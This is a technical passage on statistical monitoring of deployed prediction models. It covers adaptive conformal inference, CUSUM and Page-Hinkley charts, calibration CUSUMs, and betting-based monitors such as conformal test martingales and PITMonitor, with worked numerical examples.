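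Refitting the model each time to recompute the errors would be far too slow, so the method works only for models whose errors can be computed without refitting. In kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted combination of past outcomes, the required error is the ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the case's own outcome in its prediction. With similarly fast updates for adding and removing cases, the computing time per step is proportional to n² instead of n⁴ for a window of n cases, a reduction by a factor of 250,000 when n = 500. Large neural networks have no such formula in general.

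Conformal PID control has three constants to choose. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice matters by running 343 versions on one simulated series with the same forecasts and scorecaster. At a 90% target, all versions covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but their interval widths differed.

Liu and colleagues' method, PID-Expert, averages the thresholds of all the versions, with weights that favor narrow intervals and penalize misses. The penalty rises when the combined interval misses and falls when it covers. It has to adjust because averaging the thresholds doesn't average their coverage. The mean interval width was 0.352, compared with 0.360 for a single version chosen in advance and 0.348 for the narrowest version with at least 90% coverage, which is known only in hindsight. PID-Expert thus achieved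 two thirds of the possible reduction in width, which was only about 3% in total. Liu and colleagues also found that narrower intervals could reduce coverage locally, especially just after abrupt shifts.

### Perfect coverage from useless sets

A procedure that ignores the data can still cover exactly 90% of outcomes in every ten cases by outputting the set of all candidates nine times, then an empty set, and repeating the cycle. Its sets contain no information, but no method can do better on long-run coverage.

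A large step turns ACI into almost the same procedure. With γ = 10, each covered outcome raises the working level by 1 and each miss lowers it by 9. From a level of 0.1, ACI outputs one ordinary set. If that set covers, the level rises to 1.1 and the next set is empty. An empty set always misses, so the level falls to −7.9 and the next eight sets contain every possible outcome. The bound in ACI's proof improves with this step, from 18 points at 1,000 outcomes to 0.1 points, so choosing the step to minimize the bound would produce useless sets.

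According to Gibbs and Candès, Bastani and colleagues raised a milder version of this objection in 2022, which is that ACI might have good coverage only because it corrects its past mistakes. Its sets would then be too small at some times and too large at others, and it would never learn the right size.

Measuring coverage over short stretches is only a partial answer. It exposes a method that misses 30% of outcomes for a year and none for the next two, but the everything-or-nothing procedure still passes easily. On four stocks, Gibbs and Candès found that DtACI's coverage errors over 500-day stretches were distributed nearly as they would be if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss, so there was little left to improve by this measure.

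Measuring the size of prediction sets reveals a problem with ordinary adaptive conformal inference (ACI). In the main tests by Wu and colleagues, ACI's average interval width was infinite for every combination of data set and forecaster. A single infinite interval is enough to make the average infinite, so the median is more informative about typical cases. For Amazon's share price with the Theta forecaster, ACI had the smallest median width of the eight methods tested. A developer should therefore record the median size and, separately, the share of sets that are empty or contain every possible value.

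A regret bound is a theoretical limit on how much a method's total loss exceeds that of a good alternative. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of outcomes. Under DtACI's loss, with stable data, the everything-or-nothing procedure has a loss of 0.09 per outcome and the ideal working level has a loss of 0.045, so the procedure's regret grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. DtACI has a regret bound for every stretch of a chosen length, and the bound depends on how much the ideal working level moved during that stretch.

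Liang and colleagues define regret directly in terms of coverage, as the sum over all steps of the gap between the target and the true probability, given the past, that the set contains the outcome. The everything-or-nothing procedure has a gap of 0.1 for a full set and 0.9 for an empty one, which averages 0.18 per step. Small regret guarantees good long-run coverage, but the converse doesn't hold.

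They also propose a method that resets the threshold when a test of recent misses detects drift. With N abrupt changes over T outcomes, its regret is of order √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and no method that sets a threshold on the same scores can do better in the worst case. For 10,000 outcomes and three changes, the formula gives an average gap of two percentage points if the unknown constant factor is 1. The result requires independent outcomes and scores trained on separate data, so, unlike ACI's guarantee, it doesn't cover every sequence.

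Another answer is to require the right miss rate among the cases that share a threshold. The everything-or-nothing procedure fails this requirement because its miss rate is zero for one threshold and 100% for the other. Bastani and colleagues designed a method called MVP (multivalid prediction) that meets the requirement in the long run and can also do so within chosen groups of cases. In tests by Gibbs and Candès, a version without groups adapted poorly to drift, and on the stock data it often performed almost exactly like a fixed working level.

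They also checked DtACI for the same property by sorting the days by working level. If the method were only correcting past mistakes, coverage would be too high at low levels and too low at high ones. Coverage was very close to 90% at most levels. This result supports DtACI on those four stocks but, unlike MVP's guarantee, does not extend to other data.

A simple way to control coverage for each group is to run separate trackers, as Gibbs and Candès did for US counties in their COVID-19 forecasts. The long-run guarantee then holds for every group, but each tracker updates only on its own group's outcomes. With eight equally common groups and η = 0.05, it takes about 2,300 outcomes across all groups to provide one tracker with the 287 needed in the running example.

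## CUSUM charts for misses and calibration

Unlike rolling refits and adaptive methods, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart alerts the developer to drift and leaves the correction to them. It adds up the evidence that misses have become more frequent, resets to zero whenever the total would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a level chosen in advance. A developer who also recalibrates continuously should chart misses against a frozen copy of the original threshold, not the updated one.

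### Deriving the chart

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge introduced the chart in 1954. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, derive it from a likelihood ratio. Suppose the outcomes are independent and follow a distribution f₀ before the change and f₁ after it. The evidence in outcome x(t) is

W(t) = ln[f₁(x(t)) / f₀(x(t))],

which is positive when the outcome is more likely under f₁. If the change came just after outcome ν, the total evidence for it at time t is W(ν+1) + … + W(t). Nobody knows ν, so the chart uses the value that gives the largest total:

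S(t) = the maximum of W(ν+1) + … + W(t) over all ν from 0 to t.

For ν = t the sum has no terms and equals zero, so S(t) is never negative. For every earlier ν, the new outcome adds W(t) to a sum that already existed, and the largest of those sums was S(t−1). Therefore

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + W(t)), with S(0) = 0.

The chart raises an alarm the first time S(t) reaches the alarm level a. The software has to store only the current value of S(t) between outcomes. Before the change, W is negative on average, so S(t) keeps falling back to zero. After the change, W is positive on average and S(t) rises, so the detection delay is roughly the alarm level divided by the average rise per outcome.

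### A chart for misses

For coverage, each outcome is either a miss or a hit (a covered outcome). In the running example, the miss rate jumps from 10% to 31.6%. The developer doesn't know the second figure in advance and might test 10% against 30%:

- a miss adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099
- a hit adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.251

With an alarm level of 7, seven misses in a row trigger an alarm, and so do 10 misses and 15 hits if the statistic doesn't return to zero along the way. At the old miss rate of 10%, the average step is −0.116. At the new miss rate of 31.6%, it is 0.316 × 1.099 − 0.684 × 0.251 = 0.176, so an alarm takes about 7/0.176 = 40 outcomes. During that time the system makes about nine more misses than it would at the old rate.

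Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave a simple lower bound on the average run length. The bound comes from starting a separate test at every outcome, each adding up W from its own starting point. If nothing has changed, the chance that a given test ever reaches a is at most e^(−a). Lorden proved that the first alarm from any of these tests then takes at least e^a outcomes on average. The CUSUM chart raises its alarm exactly when the first of these tests does, so its average run length is also at least e^a.

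The bound is safe but loose. Tests that start at neighboring outcomes share nearly all their data and tend to raise false alarms together, so the collection has far fewer separate chances to go wrong than the theorem allows for. The statistic also jumps past the alarm level instead of landing on it. Following the statistic from one return to zero to the next gives a much better estimate:

| Alarm level | Detection delay | Average run length, lower bound | Average run length, estimate |
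|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 1,100 | 15,600 |
| 9.2 | 52 | 10,000 | 141,000 |

The gap is even wider for rare events. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues computed exact run lengths for a chart that tests a 1% rate of defective items against 2.5%. At their alarm level, the bound gives about 132 items, while the exact average run length is 29,249. A developer who uses the bound to set the level will therefore set it higher than necessary, which delays detection. In the running example, a level of 6.6 is enough for an average run length of about 10,000, and it shortens the delay by about 15 outcomes compared with a level of 9.2.

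A chart with an average run length of 10,000 outcomes can raise a false alarm much sooner. False alarms occur at a nearly constant rate, so about one such chart in ten raises one within the first 1,000 outcomes, and half do within 7,000.

### In what sense the chart is optimal

Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over every possible change date and sequence of outcomes before it. For a CUSUM chart, the worst case is a change that occurs when the statistic is zero. He proved that no rule with an average run length of γ can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ divided by the average of W after the change, and that the CUSUM chart comes close to this limit when γ is large. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that, for every average run length, the chart has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length.

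Both results assume independent outcomes and known distributions before and after the change, and both depend on the worst-case criterion. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a comparison of CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change dates instead of keeping only the largest. CUSUM had the shorter expected delay when the change came early in the stream but the longer one when it came late.

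In Lorden's limit, detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Multiplying the average run length by ten adds 2.3 to the alarm level, which delays detection by about 13 outcomes in the running example.

### Starting the chart above zero

A fault is more likely than usual just after a developer releases a new threshold. Saccucci and colleagues recommend a head start, which means setting S(0) to half the alarm level. In the running example, a faulty release then triggers an alarm after about 20 outcomes instead of 40. If the release is sound, the statistic usually drifts down to zero, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm first. The chemical company DuPont has used head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUM charts a day.

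Head starts have also misled researchers. Some papers reported that a chart based on the number of good items between defects performs better than one that records every item. Saccucci and colleagues show that the two charts are equivalent, and that the first appeared better because its starting value gave it a head start.

### The Page-Hinkley test is the same chart

Machine-learning papers on drift often use the Page-Hinkley test. As *NOMAD* (2025) describes it, the test adds up the difference between each observation and an expected mean, subtracting a small tolerance each time. It signals drift when the sum exceeds its lowest past value by more than a threshold.

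The Page-Hinkley test is a CUSUM chart in another notation. Let G be the gap between the sum and its lowest value so far. G is zero if a new observation takes the sum to a new low, and otherwise changes by the amount the observation added. This is the CUSUM rule G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + increment). For the chart of misses, dividing every W by 1.350 gives 0.814 for a miss and −0.186 for a hit. A Page-Hinkley test with an expected mean of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.086 and a threshold of 5.19 therefore raises its alarms at the same outcomes as the CUSUM chart with a level of 7.

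Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, explain that the test has two names because writers on quality control cite Page's 1954 paper, while writers on drift cite both that paper and a 1971 paper by D. V. Hinkley. They also correct a common claim that the test requires normally distributed data, noting that statisticians have designed CUSUM charts for many other distributions.

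Quality engineers fix the expected mean in advance, from a target or a baseline sample, while drift detectors usually use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. After a change, this running average moves toward the new rate, which makes the change harder to detect. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 31.6% after 200 outcomes, using the running average lengthens the typical delay from about 40 outcomes to 48. If it jumps after only 50 outcomes, the gap peaks at about 3.4 on its average path, well short of the 5.19 needed for a signal, and the test may never signal at all. A developer using conformal prediction sets the target miss rate in advance, so has no reason to use a running average when monitoring coverage.

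Some versions also multiply the old sum by a forgetting factor at each step. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that a factor of 1 gives the classical test and smaller values give more weight to recent deviations. Neither the equivalence with CUSUM nor the e^a bound holds for a factor below 1.

### Choosing the smallest shift worth catching

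A chart that tests 10% against 30% climbs only when the true miss rate is above 18.6%, the point at which hits and misses balance. Below that, an alarm requires an unlucky run of misses. Testing against a miss rate closer to the target catches smaller changes but responds more slowly to large ones. The table compares two charts with alarm levels set for an average run length of about 10,000:

| True miss rate after the change | Delay, testing 10% against 15% (level 4.6) | Delay, testing 10% against 30% (level 6.6) |
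|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 340 | 660 |
| 21.5% | 105 | 100 |
| 31.6% | 52 | 36 |

The developer should therefore choose the smallest shift that would justify action. On the 30% chart, a rise to 14.7% is hard to distinguish from no change, which is acceptable if nobody would refit the threshold for five extra misses per hundred cases. Choosing too small a shift delays the alarm by only 16 outcomes in the last row, compared with 320 in the first row for choosing too large a shift.

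Franck and colleagues mention the convention in surgical monitoring of looking for a doubling or halving of the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 10% miss rate to 18.2%. They advise asking people who know the application how large a departure would have to be to matter.

### Using the scores instead of the misses

Counting misses discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. In the running example, a chart can use the scores s themselves. The likelihood ratio of exponential distributions with means 2 and 1 gives

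W = s/2 − ln 2.

After the change, the average step is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, so the chart takes about 23 outcomes, instead of 40, to reach an alarm level of 7. The lower bound on the average run length is the same.

The advantage of monitoring the score instead of counting misses grows when misses are rare. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, studied processes with very low defect rates and found that estimating such a rate accurately can take an unrealistically large sample. They recommend monitoring a continuous quantity instead. For a developer with a 99% coverage target, the score is such a quantity.

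The chart of scores requires the correct distribution for scores before the change, while the chart of misses requires only the 10% target. If real scores have a heavier upper tail than the assumed distribution, large scores will cause more false alarms than the bound allows.

### A CUSUM chart for stated probabilities

For a model that states the probability of a yes-or-no event, Franck and colleagues propose a calibration CUSUM. It tests good calibration against the alternative that an event with stated probability p occurs with probability

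g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ).

On the log-odds scale, g multiplies by γ and then adds ln δ, which is the intercept-and-slope correction from rolling recalibration in different notation. With δ = γ = 1, it leaves p unchanged. Each outcome contributes W = ln(g(p)/p) if the event occurs and W = ln((1−g(p))/(1−p)) if it doesn't, and the usual CUSUM recursion adds up these values.

A single alternative covers only one kind of miscalibration, so the researchers describe four one-sided charts. The last two columns show what each chart adds after a prediction of 90%:

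| Chart | δ, γ | What it looks for | If the event occurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up | 2, 1 | Events more common than stated | +0.05 | −0.64 |
| Shift down | ½, 1 | Events less common than stated | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Scale down | 1, ½ | Overconfidence | −0.18 | +0.92 |
| Scale up | 1, 2 | Underconfidence | +0.09 | −2.10 |

The shift-down and scale-down charts both rise when a 90% prediction fails, but they differ at low probabilities. If an event predicted at 10% occurs, the scale-down chart rises because the prediction was too extreme, while the shift-down chart falls.

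A fixed alarm level would give an uneven false-alarm rate, because the possible steps depend on the stated probabilities and these vary from case to case. Franck and colleagues compute a new limit at each time point by simulation:

1. Draw thousands of artificial outcomes from the current stated probabilities, as if the model were perfectly calibrated.
2. Use them to update thousands of artificial copies of the statistic.
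3. Set the limit at a high quantile of the copies, such as the 99.5th percentile.
4. Discard the copies above the limit and resample the next time point's starting values from the rest.

If there has been no false alarm so far, the chance of one at each time point is then 0.5%, so the average run length should be 200. The method uses only predictions and outcomes, so it also works for a vendor's model whose internals the customer can't see.

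### How quickly the calibration chart responds

In simulations with stated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average run length under good calibration was between 205 and 234 time points. It was a little above 200 because discrete outcomes limit the statistic to certain values. When the researchers doubled or halved either the odds or the scale, the average delay was between 14 and 43 time points. With one outcome per time point, the average delay was 28 time points for overconfidence, 37 for doubled odds, 38 for halved odds and 43 for underconfidence.

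With three outcomes per time point, the delay in detecting doubled odds fell to 20 time points, but that is about 59 outcomes, compared with 37 when there was one outcome per time point. Both settings had the same false-alarm rate per time point, so the larger batches produced a third as many false alarms per outcome, and an alarm required more evidence.

These delays are short because the average run length is only 200. At that setting, a service with 100 outcomes a day would have a false alarm every two days on average. For doubled odds, the average evidence per outcome is only 0.039, so raising the average run length to 10,000 would add roughly ln(50)/0.039 = 100 outcomes to the delay of 37.

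The simulation results are less general than the range suggests, for two reasons. First, the researchers drew only one sequence of stated probabilities for each setting and varied only the outcomes. In one setting, the 10th and 25th percentiles of the delay were both 21 time points, which suggests that alarms clustered where the limit happened to be easy to cross. Second, the researchers always tested the chart on exactly the shift it was designed to find.

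### Unfamiliar objects in an image stream

The same paper tests the chart on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A neural network estimated the probability that each picture showed a vehicle. Its raw outputs were so overconfident that the best correction (δ = 0.89, γ = 0.17) turns 99% into 66%. The researchers therefore recalibrated the network on 2,500 images before monitoring it.

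The main test excluded all birds and airplanes from the training and recalibration data. The first 3,500 monitored images contained none either. From image 3,501 on, half the images showed birds or airplanes. The scale-down chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, when about 16 of the 33 images since the change would have shown birds or airplanes. The limit allowed one false alarm per 100,000 images on average, so an oversensitive setting does not explain the quick response.

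Of the four charts, only shift up and scale down detected the change. A team running just one of the other two would have missed it, which is a good reason to run all four when the form of miscalibration is unknown.

There is less evidence on false alarms. In a control run with all ten kinds of object in the training data, the chart raised no alarms over 7,500 images. A chart with a true average run length of only 10,000 images would also raise none nearly half the time. Franck and colleagues also point out that new kinds of objects would normally appear occasionally rather than suddenly make up half of all images, and that an alarm would then take longer.

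### A baseline that isn't quite right

The run lengths so far assume that the miss rate before the change is exactly 10%, but with 200 calibration cases, threshold noise can leave it at 12% or more. This has a large effect on the chart of misses with an alarm level of 7:

| True miss rate without drift | Average run length |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15,600 |
| 12% | 3,500 |
| 14% | 1,100 |

An error of two percentage points makes false alarms more than four times as frequent. A developer who fit the threshold without a safety margin can guard against this by testing 12% against 30% instead of 10% against 30%.

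Charts that estimate their baseline from data have the same weakness. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts for normally distributed measurements, with the mean and standard deviation estimated from 50 past cases. They set the alarm level for an average run length of 100. Only about half the charts reached that target, and more than a fifth had a true average run length below 50. In a similar simulation, the run lengths still varied substantially with 1,000 past cases.

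Their remedy is to raise the alarm level by an amount that reflects the uncertainty in the baseline. Software draws many artificial baselines from the real one by sampling with replacement. For each, it calculates how far the alarm level chosen from the artificial baseline falls short of the level the real baseline requires. The developer then adds the 90th percentile of these shortfalls to the original level. In the simulations, this gave an average run length of at least 100 about 90% of the time, and detection delays grew only slightly. Sampling from past cases also worked for skewed data, where a version that assumed a normal distribution did not achieve the intended run length.

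The amount of baseline data needed depends on the chart. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of baseline measurements for a firm run-length guarantee. Lee and colleagues found that charts of rare yes-or-no events are more affected by estimation error than simpler charts are.

A correct average can also become wrong when the mix of cases changes. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations of charts set for an average run length of 400. The actual average was between 267 and 443 for charts that ignored differences between cases, and close to 400 for charts that adjusted for them. The calibration CUSUM's simulated limits adjust for these differences automatically because they use each case's stated probability. A chart of misses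 doesn't, because it uses the same expected miss rate of 10% for easy and hard cases.

### Outcomes that arrive in clusters

If one miss makes the next more likely, the chart counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose every question reaches the system twice in a row and the model's two answers are either both covered or both missed. Each independent result then moves the statistic twice as far as it should, so an alarm level of 7 protects against false alarms only as well as a level of 3.5 would. The average run length falls from 15,600 outcomes to about 900, even though the miss rate is still 10%. That is below the 1,100 that the bound guarantees for independent outcomes.

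Real streams have milder versions of this problem, such as several questions about one document or forecasts for consecutive hours of the same storm. In theory, the solution is to compute each W from the outcome's probability given all earlier outcomes. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) reviews T. L. Lai's proof that a CUSUM chart built this way is still asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) also describes the theory for dependent observations as asymptotic, so the theory doesn't give exact run lengths for a particular stream.

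It also requires a model of how the outcomes depend on each other, which few developers have. Two simpler options are to feed the chart one outcome per document or user session, and to set the alarm level by replaying blocks of past data from a stable period. Replaying individual outcomes in random order would break up the clusters and set the alarm level too low.

### Many charts at once

Xie and colleagues define a chart's false-alarm rate as one divided by its average run length, and the rates of separate charts add up. If K independent charts each have an average run length of 10,000 and all receive an outcome at every step, the first false alarm comes after about 10,000/K steps, which is 2,500 for four charts and about 310 for 32. The four calibration charts use the same outcomes, so they aren't independent and their false alarms partly coincide. Their first false alarm therefore comes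 somewhat later than 2,500 steps on average.

Adding ln K to each alarm level, where K is the number of charts, restores the original protection. For four charts of misses like the one in the running example, this raises each level by 1.4 and adds eight outcomes to the delay. For 32 charts, it raises each level by 3.5 and adds 20 outcomes.

If each task has its own chart and each outcome goes to only one chart, the extra charts don't raise more false alarms per outcome than a single chart would. With eight equally common tasks, for example, each chart receives only an eighth of the outcomes. The drawback is delay, as with separate adaptive trackers, because collecting 40 outcomes from one task takes about 320 across the whole service. If a model update harms all the tasks at once, a single chart of all misses will detect it much sooner.

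### Detecting too few misses

The chart of misses can't detect over-coverage. When the mean score in the running example halves and the miss rate drops to 1%, the statistic stays near zero. Detecting this drop requires a second chart that tests 10% against a lower rate, such as 3%. In this chart, a miss subtracts 1.204 and a hit adds 0.075. At a true miss rate of 1%, the average step is 0.062, so the statistic takes about 113 outcomes to reach an alarm level of 7, nearly three times as long as it takes to detect a doubling.

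The delay is long because a hit is expected either way, so it provides little evidence. Even 93 hits in a row, starting from a statistic of zero, do not trigger an alarm. Designing the chart for exactly 1% would shorten the delay only to about 98 outcomes. A developer who runs both charts can give the one for over-coverage a lower alarm level if oversized sets do less harm than missed answers and someone is willing to investigate the extra false alarms.

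## Monitors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A CUSUM chart with an average run length of 10,000 outcomes will eventually raise a false alarm. Other monitors keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm below a limit the developer chooses, such as 5%, however often someone checks them. They are slower to detect a real change, because the longer they have run, the more evidence they need to raise an alarm.

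### Why a daily 5% test fails

If a team runs a separate 5% test on each day's outcomes, the probability of having no false alarms in t days is 0.95^t. That probability is less than one half after 14 days and about seven in a billion after a year.

Testing all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest day's, makes the tests overlap, so false alarms build up more slowly but don't stop. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an event with a true probability of 60% and computed an ordinary lower bound that should exceed the true probability 10% of the time. The bound met that error rate at any single sample size. But when they recomputed it as up to 1,000 outcomes arrived, the share of streams in which it had exceeded the true probability at least once quickly passed 10%.

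The team could instead divide the 5% among the days, testing on day i at a level of 0.05 × 6/(π²i²). These levels add up to 5%, but the level on day 100 is only three in a million. The division also does not account for the overlap between the tests, so it requires more evidence than necessary. In the same simulation, this approach gave clearly looser bounds than a method based on betting.

### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

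A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each outcome, bets that the stream has changed. The bets must be fair, meaning that if nothing has changed, each one multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average. In the running example, the miss rate without drift is 10%. A gambler who suspects it has risen to 30% can use a bet that multiplies the wealth by 3 after a miss and by about 0.778 after a hit. This bet is fair because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 ≈ 1.

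| Outcome | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Hit | 0.778 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Hit | 0.778 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Miss | 3 | 5.44 |
| 5 | Miss | 3 | 16.33 |
| 6 | Hit | 0.778 | 12.70 |
| 7 | Miss | 3 | 38.11 |

If there is no change, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which happens here at the seventh outcome. The inequality holds because the average wealth without a change can't exceed 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of unchanged streams reached 20, those streams alone would push the average above 1.

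The CUSUM chart of misses moves in steps of log 3 and log 0.778, so it tracks the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, except that it resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The resets let the chart react quickly after a long quiet period, but Ville's inequality no longer holds, so the chart always raises a false alarm eventually.

Without top-ups, the gambler loses almost all their wealth during a quiet period. At a 10% miss rate, the wealth typically shrinks by 11% per outcome, to about 10^−50 after 1,000 outcomes. If the miss rate then jumps to 31.6%, the gambler needs about 680 outcomes to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 17 if the jump had come at the start.

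The remedy is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible start time. The gambler who starts at outcome s receives a share w(s) and holds it as cash until then. Because the shares add up to 1 and every bet is fair, Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth. The gambler who starts just after the change has only a small share, but has lost none of it on earlier bets.

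### Conformal test martingales

These bets are fair only if the miss rate before the change is 10%. If threshold noise has left it at 12%, the average multiplier is 1.044, so the wealth grows on average even without drift. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by betting on ranks. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler who makes fair bets.

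After each outcome, the monitor computes a p-value, which is the share of all the scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with a random adjustment that spreads it evenly between the possible ranks. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. Any function f(p) that is never negative and averages 1 over that interval is then a fair bet. With f(p) = 0.15 × p^(−0.85), a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.27. The wealth grows only when the new score is among the highest 11%.

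*Retrain or not retrain*, a 2021 paper by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, proposes using such martingales to signal when a deployed model needs retraining. But the evidence of a change weakens over time, because the new scores join the pool against which the monitor ranks later ones. In the running example, the average p-value drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when the mean score doubles. If the change comes after 100 outcomes, the average rises back to 0.42 by the 200th outcome and 0.46 by the 400th.

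Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal martingales on a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten points. When the shift was present from the first outcome, the martingales' wealth never grew, because the stream was exchangeable. When the shift began after 100 normal outcomes, few of the 50 runs raised an alarm.

Early changes are hard to detect for any monitor that assumes nothing about the data. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that if the change comes after a fixed number of outcomes, any such monitor detects some changes with a probability barely above its false-alarm limit. Waiting doesn't help, because outcomes after the change give no information about the old distribution.

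### How PITMonitor works

Farran applies betting to calibration in a method called PITMonitor. It starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. If a model forecasts a delivery time with a normal distribution around 32 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, a delivery after 37 minutes has a PIT of 0.84. A calibrated model's PITs are uniform between 0 and 1. An overconfident model's PITs pile up near both ends. After each outcome, the monitor takes five steps:

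1. Compute the PIT.
2. Rank it among all the PITs so far and turn the rank into a p-value.
3. Find the p-value's bin in a histogram of the earlier p-values. The payoff e(t) is the number of bins times the share of earlier p-values in that bin, counting one imaginary p-value per bin at the start.
4. Update the wealth: M(t) = e(t) × (M(t−1) + w(t)), where w(t) = 1/(t(t+1)).
5. Raise an alarm if M(t) is at least 1/δ. Otherwise, add the p-value to the histogram.

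Suppose there are four bins and the first three p-values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The histogram starts with one count in each bin, so the first payoff is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and M(1) = 0.5. The second p-value falls in the same bin as the first, which now holds two of the five counts, so the payoff is 4 × 2/5 = 1.6 and M(2) = 1.6 × (0.5 + 1/6) = 1.07. The third falls in a bin with one of the six counts, so the payoff is 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 and the wealth M(3) drops to 0.77.

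The term w(t) is the stake of the gambler who starts at outcome t, so one line of arithmetic can track all the gamblers. After t outcomes, the gamblers who haven't started yet hold a total of 1/(t+1). Adding this to M(t) gives the total wealth in a fair game that started with 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In Farran's tests with a 5% limit, the monitor raised false alarms on 3.8% of streams.

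PITMonitor's signal fades, as it does in other methods that rank new values among all earlier ones. A long quiet period also fills the histogram with uniform p-values, so it takes longer to reflect a new pattern. With ten bins, Farran's formula for the average payoff gives 1.57 for the ranks of the doubled scores in the running example, once the histogram fully matches the new pattern. But 100 outcomes after the change, the average payoff is only 1.05 if the quiet period lasted 1,000 outcomes and 1.006 if it lasted 10,000. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time. A reset doesn't affect the guarantee, since the bets remain fair as long as they depend only on earlier p-values.

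The method tests whether the distribution of PITs stays the same, not whether it is uniform. It therefore raises no alarm for a model that is badly calibrated from the start, and may raise one when calibration improves. Someone has to compare the histograms of PITs from before and after the alarm to see which way calibration moved. The guarantee assumes that PITs are independent and identically distributed when nothing is wrong, so seasonal swings can cause false alarms.

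### Comparing new scores with a fixed reference set

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signal from fading by ranking every new score against a fixed reference set. New scores never join the set, so the average p-value in the running example stays at 1/3 for as long as the change lasts. But a fixed set has sampling errors, so even without drift the average p-value can differ from 1/2, and a gambler could grow rich by betting on that difference.

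Their method therefore taxes every bet. The wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε],

where η is the direction and size of the bet, between −1 and 1, ε is the margin of error of the reference distribution, and κ is a constant that keeps the result from going negative. A bet gains only if p differs from 1/2 by more than ε in the right direction. At 95% confidence, a standard margin is 0.043 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.096 for 200. Doubling the mean score moves the average p-value by 0.167, which exceeds both. An increase to 1.2 moves it by 0.045, so it is barely detectable with 1,000 reference scores and undetectable with 200. The reference set itself can be unlucky 5% of the time, so with a betting limit of 5%, the total lifetime false-alarm probability is up to 9.75%.

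As before, the monitor gradually loses its betting wealth during the quiet period before a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that if the bet never changes, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of that period. The original method adjusts its bets using settings that the user has to tune, but it still slowed down in tests.

Their alternative, published in October 2026, treats each bet as a portfolio of three assets: cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower scores. It averages over all fixed portfolios, weighting each by the wealth it would have earned so far. It starts a new average at every outcome and divides the initial wealth among these averages, giving the one that starts at outcome s a share roughly proportional to 1/(s ln² s). The user chooses only the false-alarm limit and the confidence level of the margin.

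In simulations, scores drawn from a normal distribution shifted upward by one standard deviation. The two methods detected an immediate shift about equally fast. When the shift came after 4,000 outcomes without a change, the original method's median delay grew from 24 to 216 outcomes. The new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 outcomes, while the original needed 245.

A second test used a sequence of up to 8,000 clean photographs followed by blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The score was the spread of an image classifier's probabilities, which can be computed without knowing the true answer. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean photographs, the median delay in detecting the corruption was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the original.

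The theory supports the trend in these results more than the specific numbers. For the doubled scores in the running example, a single constant term in the delay bound exceeds 12,000 outcomes. The exact method's memory use also grows with the square of the stream's length, which makes it impractical for streams of millions of outcomes.

### The delay that no monitor can avoid

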